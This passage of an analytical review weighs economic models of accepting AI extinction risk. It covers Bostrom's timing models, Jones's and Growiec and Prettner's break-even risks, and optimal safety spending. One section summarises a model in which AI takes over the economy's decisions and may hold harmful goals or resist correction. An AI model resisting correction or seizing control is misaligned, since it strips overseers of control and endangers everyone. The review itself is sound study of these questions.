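| 10% | 2.2 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

"Impossible" means the loss from the delay would exceed the gain from removing the whole risk. At higher starting risks, a smaller reduction is enough to justify the delay, because people who die during it would have been less likely to survive the launch.

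If the risk of extinction starts at 10%, a two-year slowdown has to reduce it to 5.5% to be worthwhile under Bostrom's death rate, but only to 8.8% under the actual one. The required reduction is larger if people discount the future and life improves after launch. For example, with a starting risk of 20% and the actual death rate, the reduction needed to justify a one-year delay rises from 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points if people discount at 3% and life becomes twice as good.

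Whether a slowdown could achieve this depends on how much safer AI becomes in that time. If researchers reduce the risk by 5% a year, it would fall from 20% to about 18% in two years. At 10% a year, it would fall to 16.2%. Neither reduction reaches the 4 percentage points required with Bostrom's death rate, but both exceed the 1.1 points required with the actual one. People can therefore disagree about whether such a slowdown is worthwhile solely because they assume different death rates.

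These figures assume that safety research continues at full speed while the rest of AI development slows down. Houlden notes that a pause alone is unlikely to make AI safer and should come with investment in safety. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could backfire. For example, development might move to less careful countries or to secret military programmes. Computing power might also build up during the pause and cause a more sudden jump in capabilities once it ends.

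A slowdown would achieve more after the dangerous system exists, if Bostrom is right that progress would be rapid at that stage. The first 1.3 years would then lower a 20% risk to about 10%, which would justify the delay at either death rate. But he estimates that the leading company is only a few months ahead of its competitors, so it could not pause for that long without losing its lead unless they agreed to pause too.

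## Whether only people alive today count

The waits in Bostrom's timing model are short partly because it gives no weight to people not yet born. In 2003 he counted everyone who might ever live and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The two papers differ mainly in whose lives they count; Bostrom still thinks AI could well cause extinction, as Haggstrom points out.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

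In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once, and each second of delay in settling these stars would mean the loss of more than 10¹³ potential lives. If computers ran simulated minds instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives per second.

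Avoiding extinction matters more than the speed these figures seem to call for, because extinction cancels this future and a delay only postpones it. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts one billion, a year's delay loses a billionth of it, and an extra percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth on average. Removing that percentage point is therefore worth 10 million years of delay, and Bostrom's figure is "over 10 million years". The risk he has in mind includes extinction and anything else that permanently and drastically limits what humanity can become.

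By this estimate, which counts future people, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. If only people alive today count, the delay must lower the risk by 0.6 percentage points, about six million times as much, assuming a starting risk of 10% and the actual death rate.

The figure of 10 million years depends on barely discounting the future. At a discount rate of 1% a year, postponing everything by one year loses about 1% of its value, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point justifies only about one year of delay. At 0.001%, it justifies about a thousand years. Bostrom says his argument still holds with some discounting, but it clearly fails at the rates economists use.

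Counting future people doesn't always rule out launching a risky AI either, because humanity could die out in other ways while it waits. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) writes that he was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. By his formula, if other dangers carry a 0.5% risk of extinction each year and safety research cuts the risk from AI by a tenth each year, people should launch AGI once its risk falls to 4.5%.

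The 2003 paper also contains an early version of the later paper's argument. Bostrom writes that, on a person-affecting view, extinction would cut about 40 years off each life now being lived, a disaster on roughly the same scale as world poverty or disease. But he thinks there is at least a 1% chance that some people alive today will live long enough to enjoy the resources of space. They would lose as much by dying of old age before the technology arrives as by dying in a catastrophe, so they have a reason to hurry its development.

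According to a footnote, this view leaves out nearly everyone not yet conceived, not just people in the distant future, because almost any large decision changes who meets whom and when they have children. Different choices therefore lead to almost entirely different people in later generations.

The 2026 paper analyzes this person-affecting case and leaves the impersonal one for future work. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

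### Why less discounting can favour the gamble

A lower discount rate gives later generations more weight. In Jones's second model, this can move the break-even risk in either direction. He assumes a singularity and lowers the discount rate minus the birth rate from 1% to −0.45%. The difference is negative because births add people faster than discounting reduces the weight each person gets.

| γ (consumption) | Mortality unchanged, rate of 1% | Mortality unchanged, rate of −0.45% | Mortality halved, rate of 1% | Mortality halved, rate of −0.45% |
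|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 91.0% |

If AI only makes people richer, those who care more about the future are more cautious, because they risk losing a longer future for the same limited gain.

Halving mortality reverses this. The future loses weight each year at a rate equal to the mortality rate plus the discount rate of −0.45%, which comes to 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. A constant yearly benefit that lasts forever is worth that benefit divided by this rate, so the future is worth about eleven times as much with AI. The break-even risk is then 1 − 1/11, or 91%. If the discount rate fell slightly further, the rate with AI would approach zero and the value of the future with AI would grow without limit, while its value without AI would remain finite. The break-even risk would therefore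 approach 100%.

This result contains some moral insight, because future people would enjoy longer lives too. But most of the 91% comes from assuming that the birth rate never changes. If it is 1% a year, the population with AI grows by 0.5% a year forever. Half of the value of using AI then comes more than 1,386 years from now, when over 8 trillion people would be alive, a thousand times as many as today.

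Jones answers this worry with an example in which the number of births per year is fixed and the break-even risk is 50% without any discounting. This shows that a large risk can be acceptable without endless population growth, but 50% is well below 91%. The next table separates the two assumptions for γ = 2 by keeping the singularity and using a discount rate of 0.55%, which Jones's −0.45% implies if the birth rate is 1%.

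| Who counts | Mortality unchanged | Mortality halved |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today | 6.2% | 36% |
| Everyone, with the same number of births each year | 3.1% | 34% |
| Everyone, with births rising as the population grows | 3.1% | 91% |

Counting future people halves the break-even risk if AI brings only wealth, since they would be rich without it. If AI also lengthens lives and the number of births stays the same, counting them makes almost no difference. The jump to 91% requires that extra people make the world better and that AI brings them into existence. Someone who accepts the first claim could still doubt the second, because families could have more children without AI.

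Endless population growth also makes delay more harmful. In the 91% case, waiting a year would have to lower the extinction risk by about half a percentage point to be worthwhile, because every later generation would be about 0.5% smaller. In *Astronomical Waste*, the number of stars limits the population, so a one-year delay loses only one year out of a billion.

### Children, descendants and a world that goes on

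Readers of the 2026 paper objected mostly to what it leaves out. One wrote on LessWrong that ordinary people want things QALYs don't capture, such as for their children to be happy, for the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Another argued that if earlier generations had followed the paper's reasoning, they would have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

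Haggstrom makes a similar complaint about preferences and holds Bostrom responsible for his choice of topic. He argues that Bostrom can disown reckless conclusions by saying he only calculated what one view implies, but that Bostrom still chose to publish this analysis now and leave the other analysis for a future that may never come. Haggstrom also anticipates the reply that people are confused and would want the gamble if they thought clearly. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he rejects the kind that offers people very long lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone.

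Bostrom replied to the readers that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct and wouldn't endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to study the parts separately. He agrees that concern for children favours waiting, but says concern for ageing parents favours hurrying, and in the paper he expects the two to roughly cancel out. That answer covers only relatives already alive. For the wish that the world not end, he refers to the impersonal analysis he hasn't written.

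A small extension of his model shows how strong that wish would have to be. In it, each person values humanity's survival as much as a certain number of extra years of their own life, and humanity survives unless AI destroys it. The table uses Bostrom's 1,400 years and his death rate of 2.5%, with safety progress of 10% a year and no discounting.

| Value of humanity's survival to each person | Break-even risk, now or never | Launch at once if risk is below |
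|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 19% |
| 40 years of their own life | 94% | 18% |
| 1,400 years | 49% | 10% |
| 14,000 years | 9% | 2% |

People who value humanity's survival as much as their own remaining 40 years would hardly change their decision, because the 1,400 years of life that AI would offer them outweigh both. The objection is stronger when AI offers less. If AI would raise their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the same concern for humanity would lower the break-even extinction risk from 33% to 20%.

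One supporter of the paper doubted that most people care strongly about the distant future. He argued that they care mainly about themselves and their living family and friends, and that falling birth rates suggest this. He also cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. They might answer differently if the question drew their attention to the generations that would never live.

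Bostrom added that governments rarely count people who might live thousands of years from now, and give little weight even to living foreigners. They spend much less on storing nuclear waste or preventing climate change than on services for today's citizens, and leave large debts to future citizens. His critic answered that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. People can care less about their descendants than about themselves and still care whether there are any. The spending figures support Bostrom's claim that governments favour the living, but they don't show that a government would accept extinction to make its citizens live longer.

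Some supporters also object to counting future people equally. If there are 10²³ of them, the 8.2 billion people now alive make up less than one part in ten trillion of the total. An impersonal planner would then let everyone now alive die without the benefits of AI for a tiny gain in safety, which one supporter called a ghastly moral stance.

### Killing 97% of people so that the rest live longer

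In a footnote, Bostrom says that the extinction probability in his models could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. One reader applied this reading to a case in which AI would certainly kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and the other 3% would live for 1,400 years. The average person could then expect 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 more years, slightly above the 40 years people have left now, so launching is the better choice under the go/no-go model. The reader expected almost everyone to find that choice abhorrent.

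He then argued that the original gamble is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the massacre, unlike extinction, would leave about 246 million survivors who could have children. Someone who rejects the massacre should therefore reject the 97% risk too.

Bostrom answered that the model shows only that life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that his later models add other considerations. But the two deals are also equivalent in those models. With safety progress of 10% a year, people launch when the risk is 18.6%, which corresponds to killing 1.5 billion people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years.

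His other two answers address the comparison itself. First, killing people may be worse than letting technology advance, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. Second, a random massacre gives everyone the same chance of survival but leaves a few people with immense lifespans and everyone else dead, whereas a failed launch kills everyone. People who care about equal outcomes could therefore prefer the launch. Neither answer resolves the reader's point that only one of the two deals can end humanity, because a purely person-affecting model does not count that difference.

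### How age, health and poverty divide the living

Even if only living people count, the best launch date differs from person to person. Bostrom notes that old or ill people have less time to wait and people with hard lives have less to lose. His models use averages, so they don't show how widely the best dates vary.

The table applies his timing rule to people of different ages. It assumes a death rate of 2% a year at age 70 that doubles every eight years, safety progress of 10% a year and no discounting. It also assumes that everyone who survives the launch has 1,400 years left.

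| Age today | Launch at once if risk is below | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | Best wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Always wait | 25 years | 29 years |
| 40 | 0.7% | 15 years | 19 years |
| 60 | 7% | 6 years | 11 years |
| 80 | 31% | None | 3 years |

If the starting risk is 20%, the best launch date is today for an 80-year-old and a quarter-century away for a 20-year-old. This conflict doesn't appear in the go/no-go model, where the break-even risk is above 95% for both. Illness can matter even more than age. A person of any age with a life expectancy of two years should want to launch at any risk below 82%.

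Poverty has a smaller effect on the timing. At a discount rate of 3% and Bostrom's average death rate, someone whose life is now 80% as good as it would be after launch should wait unless the risk is below 19%. For someone whose life is 40% as good, the limit is 27%.

Bostrom reports that people in rich countries have more years left to live on average than people in poor countries, even though poor countries have younger populations. This gap is much smaller than the gap in life expectancy at birth, which can exceed 25 years. He concludes that poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch. This assumes that the new medicine reaches them.

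The group of living people also changes during the wait. If today's population planned only for itself, at the actual death rate, it would wait 15 years from a starting risk of 50% and launch when the risk had fallen to about 10%. By then, many older people would have died and other people would have been born. If whoever was alive decided again each year, they would wait about five years longer, until the risk was 6%. Bostrom mentions a more extreme version, in which healthy, fairly young people are always in charge and each new cohort finds its own reasons to delay.

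### Extra weight for the worst-off

On a prioritarian view, a benefit counts for more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, since the sick, the old and the poor have the most to gain and are least able to wait.

With equal weights and the death rates above, a group with equal numbers of 40-year-olds and 80-year-olds should launch at once if the risk is below 18%. That limit rises to 23% if each 80-year-old's interests count double, and falls to 13% if each 40-year-old's do. Giving extra weight to the worse off can therefore raise or lower the limit, depending on which age group is worse off.

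Bostrom considers several answers to who counts as unlucky. The old deserve priority if the unlucky are those with few years left, and the young do if the unlucky are those who have lived the fewest years so far. He rejects the second view with the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 from a genetic disease. A single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just for being younger, when each would die at 30 without the medicine and at 50 with it.

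He finds it more plausible to compare total lifespans. In rich countries, children can expect several decades of medical progress, while centenarians have already lived longer than most people will. People now around 80 therefore have the shortest expected total lifespans, so this measure also favours an earlier launch. In poor countries, many infants die, and he leaves open whether the measure favours an earlier or later launch there.

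All of these comparisons rank people by how they would fare without AI. Priority could instead go to whoever ends up worst off. A child who dies at five in a failed launch has a much shorter life than an 80-year-old who dies of cancer during a delay. Giving the child extra weight would favour waiting, so prioritising the worst-off doesn't necessarily shorten the wait.

### Whether a full life ends at seventy

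Bostrom also discusses the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer adds little. AI offers much less benefit on this view, because a 40-year-old can already expect about 28 of the 30 years before 70 at the death rates used above. A successful launch would raise this to almost 30, which would justify an extinction risk of only 5%. If the launch also made life twice as good, the break-even risk would be about 53%.

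A person over 70 would have little to gain or lose from extra years, while the young could lose most of what they have a claim to. Giving priority to the worst-off would then mean protecting the young, and Bostrom accepts that the best launch date would be significantly later.

He thinks people who hold this view confuse age with the problems that now come with it, such as pain, lost abilities, loneliness and the deaths of friends. He sees no reason why a year at 75 should be worth less than one at 35 if AI restored people's health and their friends lived on too.

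He also cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. People who made decisions on their behalf underestimated how much the patients valued their remaining time, and patients still alive a year later were even less willing to trade it. The study is good evidence that people over 70 still value their lives, even in poor health. But the trade covered only a single year, so the results don't show whether the ninth century of a life would be worth as much as the first.

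## What changes when spending or growth can lower the risk

A risk that is worth taking can still be worth reducing. In Jones's second model, with γ = 2, AI that halves mortality and raises growth to 10% a year brings the value of the future to 458 years of today's consumption if extinction is avoided. At a 10% extinction risk, the expected value is 412 years, compared with 325 without AI. Removing one percentage point of that risk would add 4.58 years.

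Jones can accept large risks in one paper and call for large safety spending in another because he addresses a different question in each. In the first, he compares using AI with never using it, while in the second he takes AI's arrival as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. A better future with AI raises both the risk worth accepting and the amount worth spending. If AI brought only faster growth, the break-even risk would fall from 29% to 4.9%, and removing one percentage point of risk would be worth 3.4 years of consumption. He had already told Stanford GSB (2024), when discussing the first paper, that any investments in reducing the risk are "really valuable".

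### Jones's case for spending on safety

Jones starts with Covid, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP in 2020 as people cut back their activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. He admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. In an earlier paper, he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether. The comparison is also loose because the cutbacks gave only partial protection, and 1.3 million Americans died anyway.

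Jones's second argument values a life at $10 million, which implies that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. Spread over two decades, that comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year. This would be the right amount only if the money removed the whole risk, so his model includes how effectively spending reduces it.

In the model, an extinction risk of δ₀ hangs over society and strikes, if at all, after T years. Until then, society spends a share s of GDP each year on safety, which lowers the risk to

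δ = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)^(sT).

Here φ is the share of the risk that money can remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share that spending one year's GDP would remove. In the baseline, the risk δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is ten years. Spending a year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. A person's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption today, or about 120 after discounting the future and allowing for the ten years people will already have lived. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

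Jones finds that spending anything is worthwhile only if

ξ × T × WTP > 1,

where WTP is what people would pay to remove the whole removable part of the risk. In the baseline, that is 0.5% of 120 years, or 0.6 years of GDP. The left side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If φ or ξ were five times smaller, or the initial risk ten times smaller, the best amount would be zero.

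Since nobody knows the inputs, Jones also runs 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from these ranges:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 0–100% |
| Share of that part removed by a year's GDP | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk strikes | 5–20 |

The best amount to spend on lowering the risk averages 8.1% of GDP a year across the simulations. It is at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in 33%. If the risk can be as high as 10%, the average rises to 20.7%. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

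### Ten years of costs counted as one

These results are hard to reconcile with Jones's inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. That spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 per person at $10 million per life.

The cause seems to be mismatched units. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption and compares it with the cost of one year's spending, although people pay for all ten years, so safety appears to cost a tenth of what it does. Once the model counts every year of spending, T drops out of the condition and the baseline value falls from 3 to 0.3. Without Jones's approximations, it is 0.42, meaning that the first dollar spent on safety brings 42 cents of benefits.

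The next table compares the two versions. In the middle column, the 5% and 10% rows follow from Jones's formula, and the other figures are his.

| Extinction risk without spending | Best yearly spending, Jones's version | Best yearly spending, all ten years counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | Nothing |
| 1% | 15.8% | Nothing |
| 2% | 23.2% | Nothing |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |
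| 1%, also counting one future generation | 29.5% | 4.9% |

With the correction, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. In the main simulations, where the risk never exceeds 2%, spending nothing would be best in roughly 85% of cases instead of a third.

Jones's broader conclusion holds up better than his baseline. He cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At those levels, optimal spending in the corrected model is still more than the 4% of GDP lost to Covid. At a 1% risk, spending is justified only if we give some weight to future people or if safety measures work better than he assumes.

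### Growiec and Prettner's stricter limits

Growiec and Prettner ask both how much risk society should accept and how much it should pay to avoid it. In the April 2026 version of their paper, AI brings explosive growth only if it takes over the economy's main decisions, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold it back. After a takeover, humanity can die out in two ways. The AI may have harmful goals from the start, or it may begin with good goals but resist correction when they turn out to be flawed. The extinction probability is therefore

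p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄,

where p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that its goals are harmful from the start, and p₄ that it can't be corrected later. If each is 50%, the total is 19%. The formula also covers permanent disempowerment, which the paper groups with extinction.

They measure welfare by adding up the discounted utility of consumption until extinction, after which utility is zero. Consumption grows by 1.75% a year without a takeover and, in their main case, by 30% a year after one. The main case also uses a discount rate of 3% and a γ for consumption of 1.5. The first three columns below show their results for 30% growth and a 3% discount rate. The last column shows the acceptable risk recalculated with Jones's assumption that a year of life is worth six years of consumption.

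| γ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date if extinction is certain | Highest acceptable risk if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% | 20 years after takeover | Anything below 100% |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years | 8% |

One passage of the paper gives 0.0028% for the main case, but its table and summary give 0.28%. With γ = 1, society would accept certain extinction after 42 years because people would by then be about 300,000 times as rich as today. With γ = 1.5, society would refuse an AI whose danger keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, even if that danger is very small at first.

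The last column shows why the paper's acceptable risks are so much lower than Jones's. Its results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life is no better than death. Average American consumption is close to $47,000 a year, so that amount would be about a dollar a year. With γ = 1.5, people at today's consumption have 99.5% of the utility that any income could give them, and a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption. For an American with 40 years left, this would make the value of a statistical life almost $1 billion, around a hundred times what the government uses. If a year of life is instead worth six years of consumption, the acceptable risk for γ = 2 is close to the 7.1% that Jones finds for a singularity without medical progress.

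The paper also leaves medical progress out of its main results. If the 3% discount rate includes a 1% mortality rate and AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk in the main case rises from 0.28% to 17%, even with the paper's extreme value of life.

Both papers support spending far more on safety. For γ = 1, Growiec and Prettner calculate that people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This is more plausible if incomes grow by 30% a year, because people would then make up for the loss in seven years. They would give up 25% even to avoid just a 1% risk of immediate extinction and another 1% risk 50 years later. For higher values of γ, they would give up nearly everything.

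These figures are the most that people would pay to remove the whole risk. How much they should spend also depends on what removing it would cost, and the paper has no function linking spending to risk. If a billion dollars were enough to make AI safe, spending a quarter of world consumption would be a waste. Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment is "colossal" by comparing what people would pay with estimates of actual effort. According to those estimates, the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020 and had about 400 people working on alignment in 2022, though they acknowledge that the number of people has surely risen since.

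### How growth could make the world safer

In the models so far, more safety means less consumption, and growth increases risk. Aschenbrenner (2020) argues in *Existential risk and growth* that growth can also reduce risk, because richer societies are willing to spend more on safety. In his model, existential risk first rises as technology advances and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Humanity may now be in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it.

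Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, develop this into a simpler model. Technology A sets how much people could consume, and they actually consume a share x of it. The rest goes to safety, either through direct spending or through bans on risky products. The yearly risk of catastrophe is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant. Better technology makes the world more dangerous if people consume everything, and consuming a smaller share makes it safer.

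Growth lowers the total risk in two ways. Humanity passes through each dangerous stage more quickly, and as people get richer, they value survival more and an extra dollar of consumption less. If technology instead stopped advancing and the yearly risk stayed at 0.1%, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting another thousand years and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand.

Long-term survival is possible in the model only under two conditions. First, β must be greater than α, so that people can make the world safer by keeping their consumption constant and putting all the gains from new technology into safety. Second, γ for consumption must be above 1. Otherwise, people value extra consumption so much that even the policy that maximizes discounted welfare leaves enough danger each year to make a catastrophe eventually certain. So a high γ, which makes people reject a gamble for wealth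 in Jones's model, makes them willing in this one to give up enough consumption for safety as they grow richer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example with γ = 1.5, growth of 2% a year and a risk that is now 0.1% a year and peaks in about 25 years. Under these assumptions, humanity has a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. Jumping ten years ahead in technology removes about 1.1 percentage points of cumulative risk and raises the chance of survival by 0.7 points.

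A small increase in the risk from AI could cancel that gain. If the faster progress also raised a one-off risk of AI causing extinction from 10% to 11%, the chance of survival would be about the same as before. The 0.1% is also a general figure for catastrophes, taken from a 2007 report by the economist Nicholas Stern, so it is weak evidence about the risk from AI.

### When faster growth makes things worse

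The result requires all technologies to speed up together, including those that make the world safer. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while other technology accelerates. The safety measures fall behind, and the chance of survival drops from a positive number to zero. An AI boom could resemble this example if the research and laws needed to control AI don't speed up too.

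Risk can also come from developing a technology rather than having it. If each new experiment carries its own risk, running the same experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. But faster growth does increase this kind of risk if the yearly danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, according to the December 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). They still conclude in that version that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high, because dangerous technologies already exist.

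According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected to the 2020 model because it ties risk to consumption, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology itself. The 2024 version makes risk depend directly on technology, and its authors think this answers his objection. The model still assumes a society that wants more safety can get it.

Rivalry may prevent that. In a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter pointed out that fear of being conquered can lead countries to spend money on dangerous technology however rich they are. Jones makes a similar point about AI companies in his interview with Gilson. Each company races because it expects the others to race whatever it does, even if all of them would prefer to slow down. Greater wealth doesn't solve this problem. Jones suggests international agreements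 like those on nuclear weapons, and a tax on AI chips to fund safety research.

### How much safety a dollar buys

According to Jones, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley conclude in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify spending large amounts on prevention, even with no weight on future generations.

The ordinary rule values each expected life saved at $10 million, so lowering the risk of death for 340 million Americans by a hundredth of a percentage point is worth $340 billion. Using the value of a statistical life is sounder here than for a 10% risk of extinction, because the change in each person's risk is as small as the changes in the wage studies. The table shows how much a given amount of spending would have to lower the risk to be worth its cost, and how much it would lower the risk at the effectiveness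 in Jones's baseline.

| Total spending | Reduction needed (percentage points) | Reduction in Jones's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.00003 | 0.00001 |
| $100 billion | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| $310 billion (1% of US GDP) | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| $3.1 trillion (10% of US GDP) | 0.09 | 0.03 |

In his August 2025 slides, Jones calls spending $100 billion to lower the risk straightforward to justify. That would be true if the spending lowered the risk by 0.003 percentage points, but his baseline assumes less than half that reduction.

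Neither figure for how well safety spending works comes from evidence about AI safety. Jones uses a uniform range from 0 to 99% because it is wide, but in doing so he already assumes that spending a year's GDP would probably remove a large part of the removable risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume diminishing returns to safety spending, partly based on Shulman and Thornley's cost-effectiveness estimates. Researchers can measure whether a safety technique makes an AI system behave better in a test, but to convert that result into a lower probability of extinction, they must guess how the test relates to a disaster that has never happened.

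How much to spend depends as much on how quickly returns diminish as on how large they are. In Jones's model, the first billion dollars lowers the risk only slightly more than the hundredth billion does. If instead every tenfold increase in total spending, starting from $50 million, lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points, then under the ordinary rule the United States should spend about $150 billion, although this would lower the risk by only 0.035 points in total. If each tenfold increase lowered the risk by only 0.001 points, it should spend about $15 billion. Under this assumption, the first few billion dollars can have a very high return even if the average return on $150 billion is low.

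A large budget might not quickly make AI much safer. The $310 billion that Jones recommends for a single year is about 6,000 times what the world reportedly spent on AI safety in 2020, and the number of experienced researchers can't grow that fast. But society can also reduce the risk by giving up output, as it did during Covid. Delaying a dangerous system or using a less capable one can cost a large share of GDP even if it requires few extra researchers.

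## Why benefit estimates are rarer and less rigorous than risk estimates

Jones can cite a survey in which AI researchers estimate the chance of an existential disaster. He has no similar source for AI's benefits, so he assumes 10% growth and halved mortality. Published figures only partly support the broader claim that people estimate AI's dangers more often and more carefully than its benefits.

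### Eight estimates side by side

Some of the best-known risk figures come from surveys such as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which collected answers from 2,778 AI researchers. The latest edition, published in September 2026, uses answers from December 2024. Respondents estimated how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

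The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe more narrowly, as an event in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. It presents a 2026 round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters". Most superforecasters earned that title by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in a US government forecasting tournament (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The median expert gives AI a 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly until 2030, and a 2% chance if it progresses slowly.

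A few weeks later, the panel answered questions about benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 years by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow.

AI developers release new models with system cards, which describe tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking. Developers usually state in these cards whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, but they don't estimate the probability of extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reviews research on AI's abilities, dangers and safeguards. It cites the researcher survey but doesn't give its own probability of extinction.

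The table adds the growth forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected from economists, and Amodei's prediction that people will live to 150.

| Estimate | Central figure | Clear outcome? | Probability or range? | Baseline? | Published method? | Possible to check later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk: extinction or disempowerment, researcher survey | 10% | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No |
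| Risk: death of over 10% of people, LEAP | 10% by 2100, rapid AI | Yes | Yes | 2%, slow AI | Yes | Yes |
| Risk: dangerous abilities, system cards | Threshold crossed or not | Yes | Rarely | Often | Partly | Yes, by repeating the tests |
| Risk: International AI Safety Report | No overall figure | Many outcomes | Not overall | Varies | Yes | In part |
| Benefit: "extremely good" outcome, researcher survey | 10% | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
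| Benefit: US life expectancy, LEAP | 95 years in 2100, rapid AI | Yes | Median | 85 years, slow AI | Yes | Yes |
| Benefit: US growth, economists | 3.5% around 2050, rapid AI | Yes | Median | 2.5%, overall forecast | Yes | Yes |
| Benefit: lifespan, Amodei | 150 years | Yes | No | 50–100 years of human research | Informal reasoning | Only once powerful AI exists |

The benefit estimates compare fairly well with the risk estimates. LEAP's life-expectancy forecast is about as rigorous as its catastrophe forecast, and the economists' growth forecasts are easier to check than the researchers' extinction probabilities. Amodei's prediction has the weakest method, but he presents it only as an essay.

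Publishing an estimate's method lets outsiders find mistakes. Readers criticized the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* for misreporting a question about how others would later judge AI progress, and the institute corrected it. Nobody can check a promise to cure all diseases this way, because it comes with no published method.

Risk and benefit estimates differ most clearly in scope. Researchers have estimated the probability of a disaster for all of humanity many times. The precisely defined benefit forecasts each measure one aspect of a good future, such as American lifespans, growth in advanced economies, worldwide deaths from three diseases or people's satisfaction with their lives. The survey's figure for an "extremely good" outcome is meant to cover all the benefits to humanity, but that outcome is not clearly defined.

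### The survey answers that people seldom quote

To get that figure, the survey asks researchers to imagine that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divide 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The table leaves out the neutral option. Its 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and its 2023 figures, based on 2,704 answers, come from *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

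| Long-run effect on humanity | Median, 2016 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 25% | 25% | 29% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 9% |

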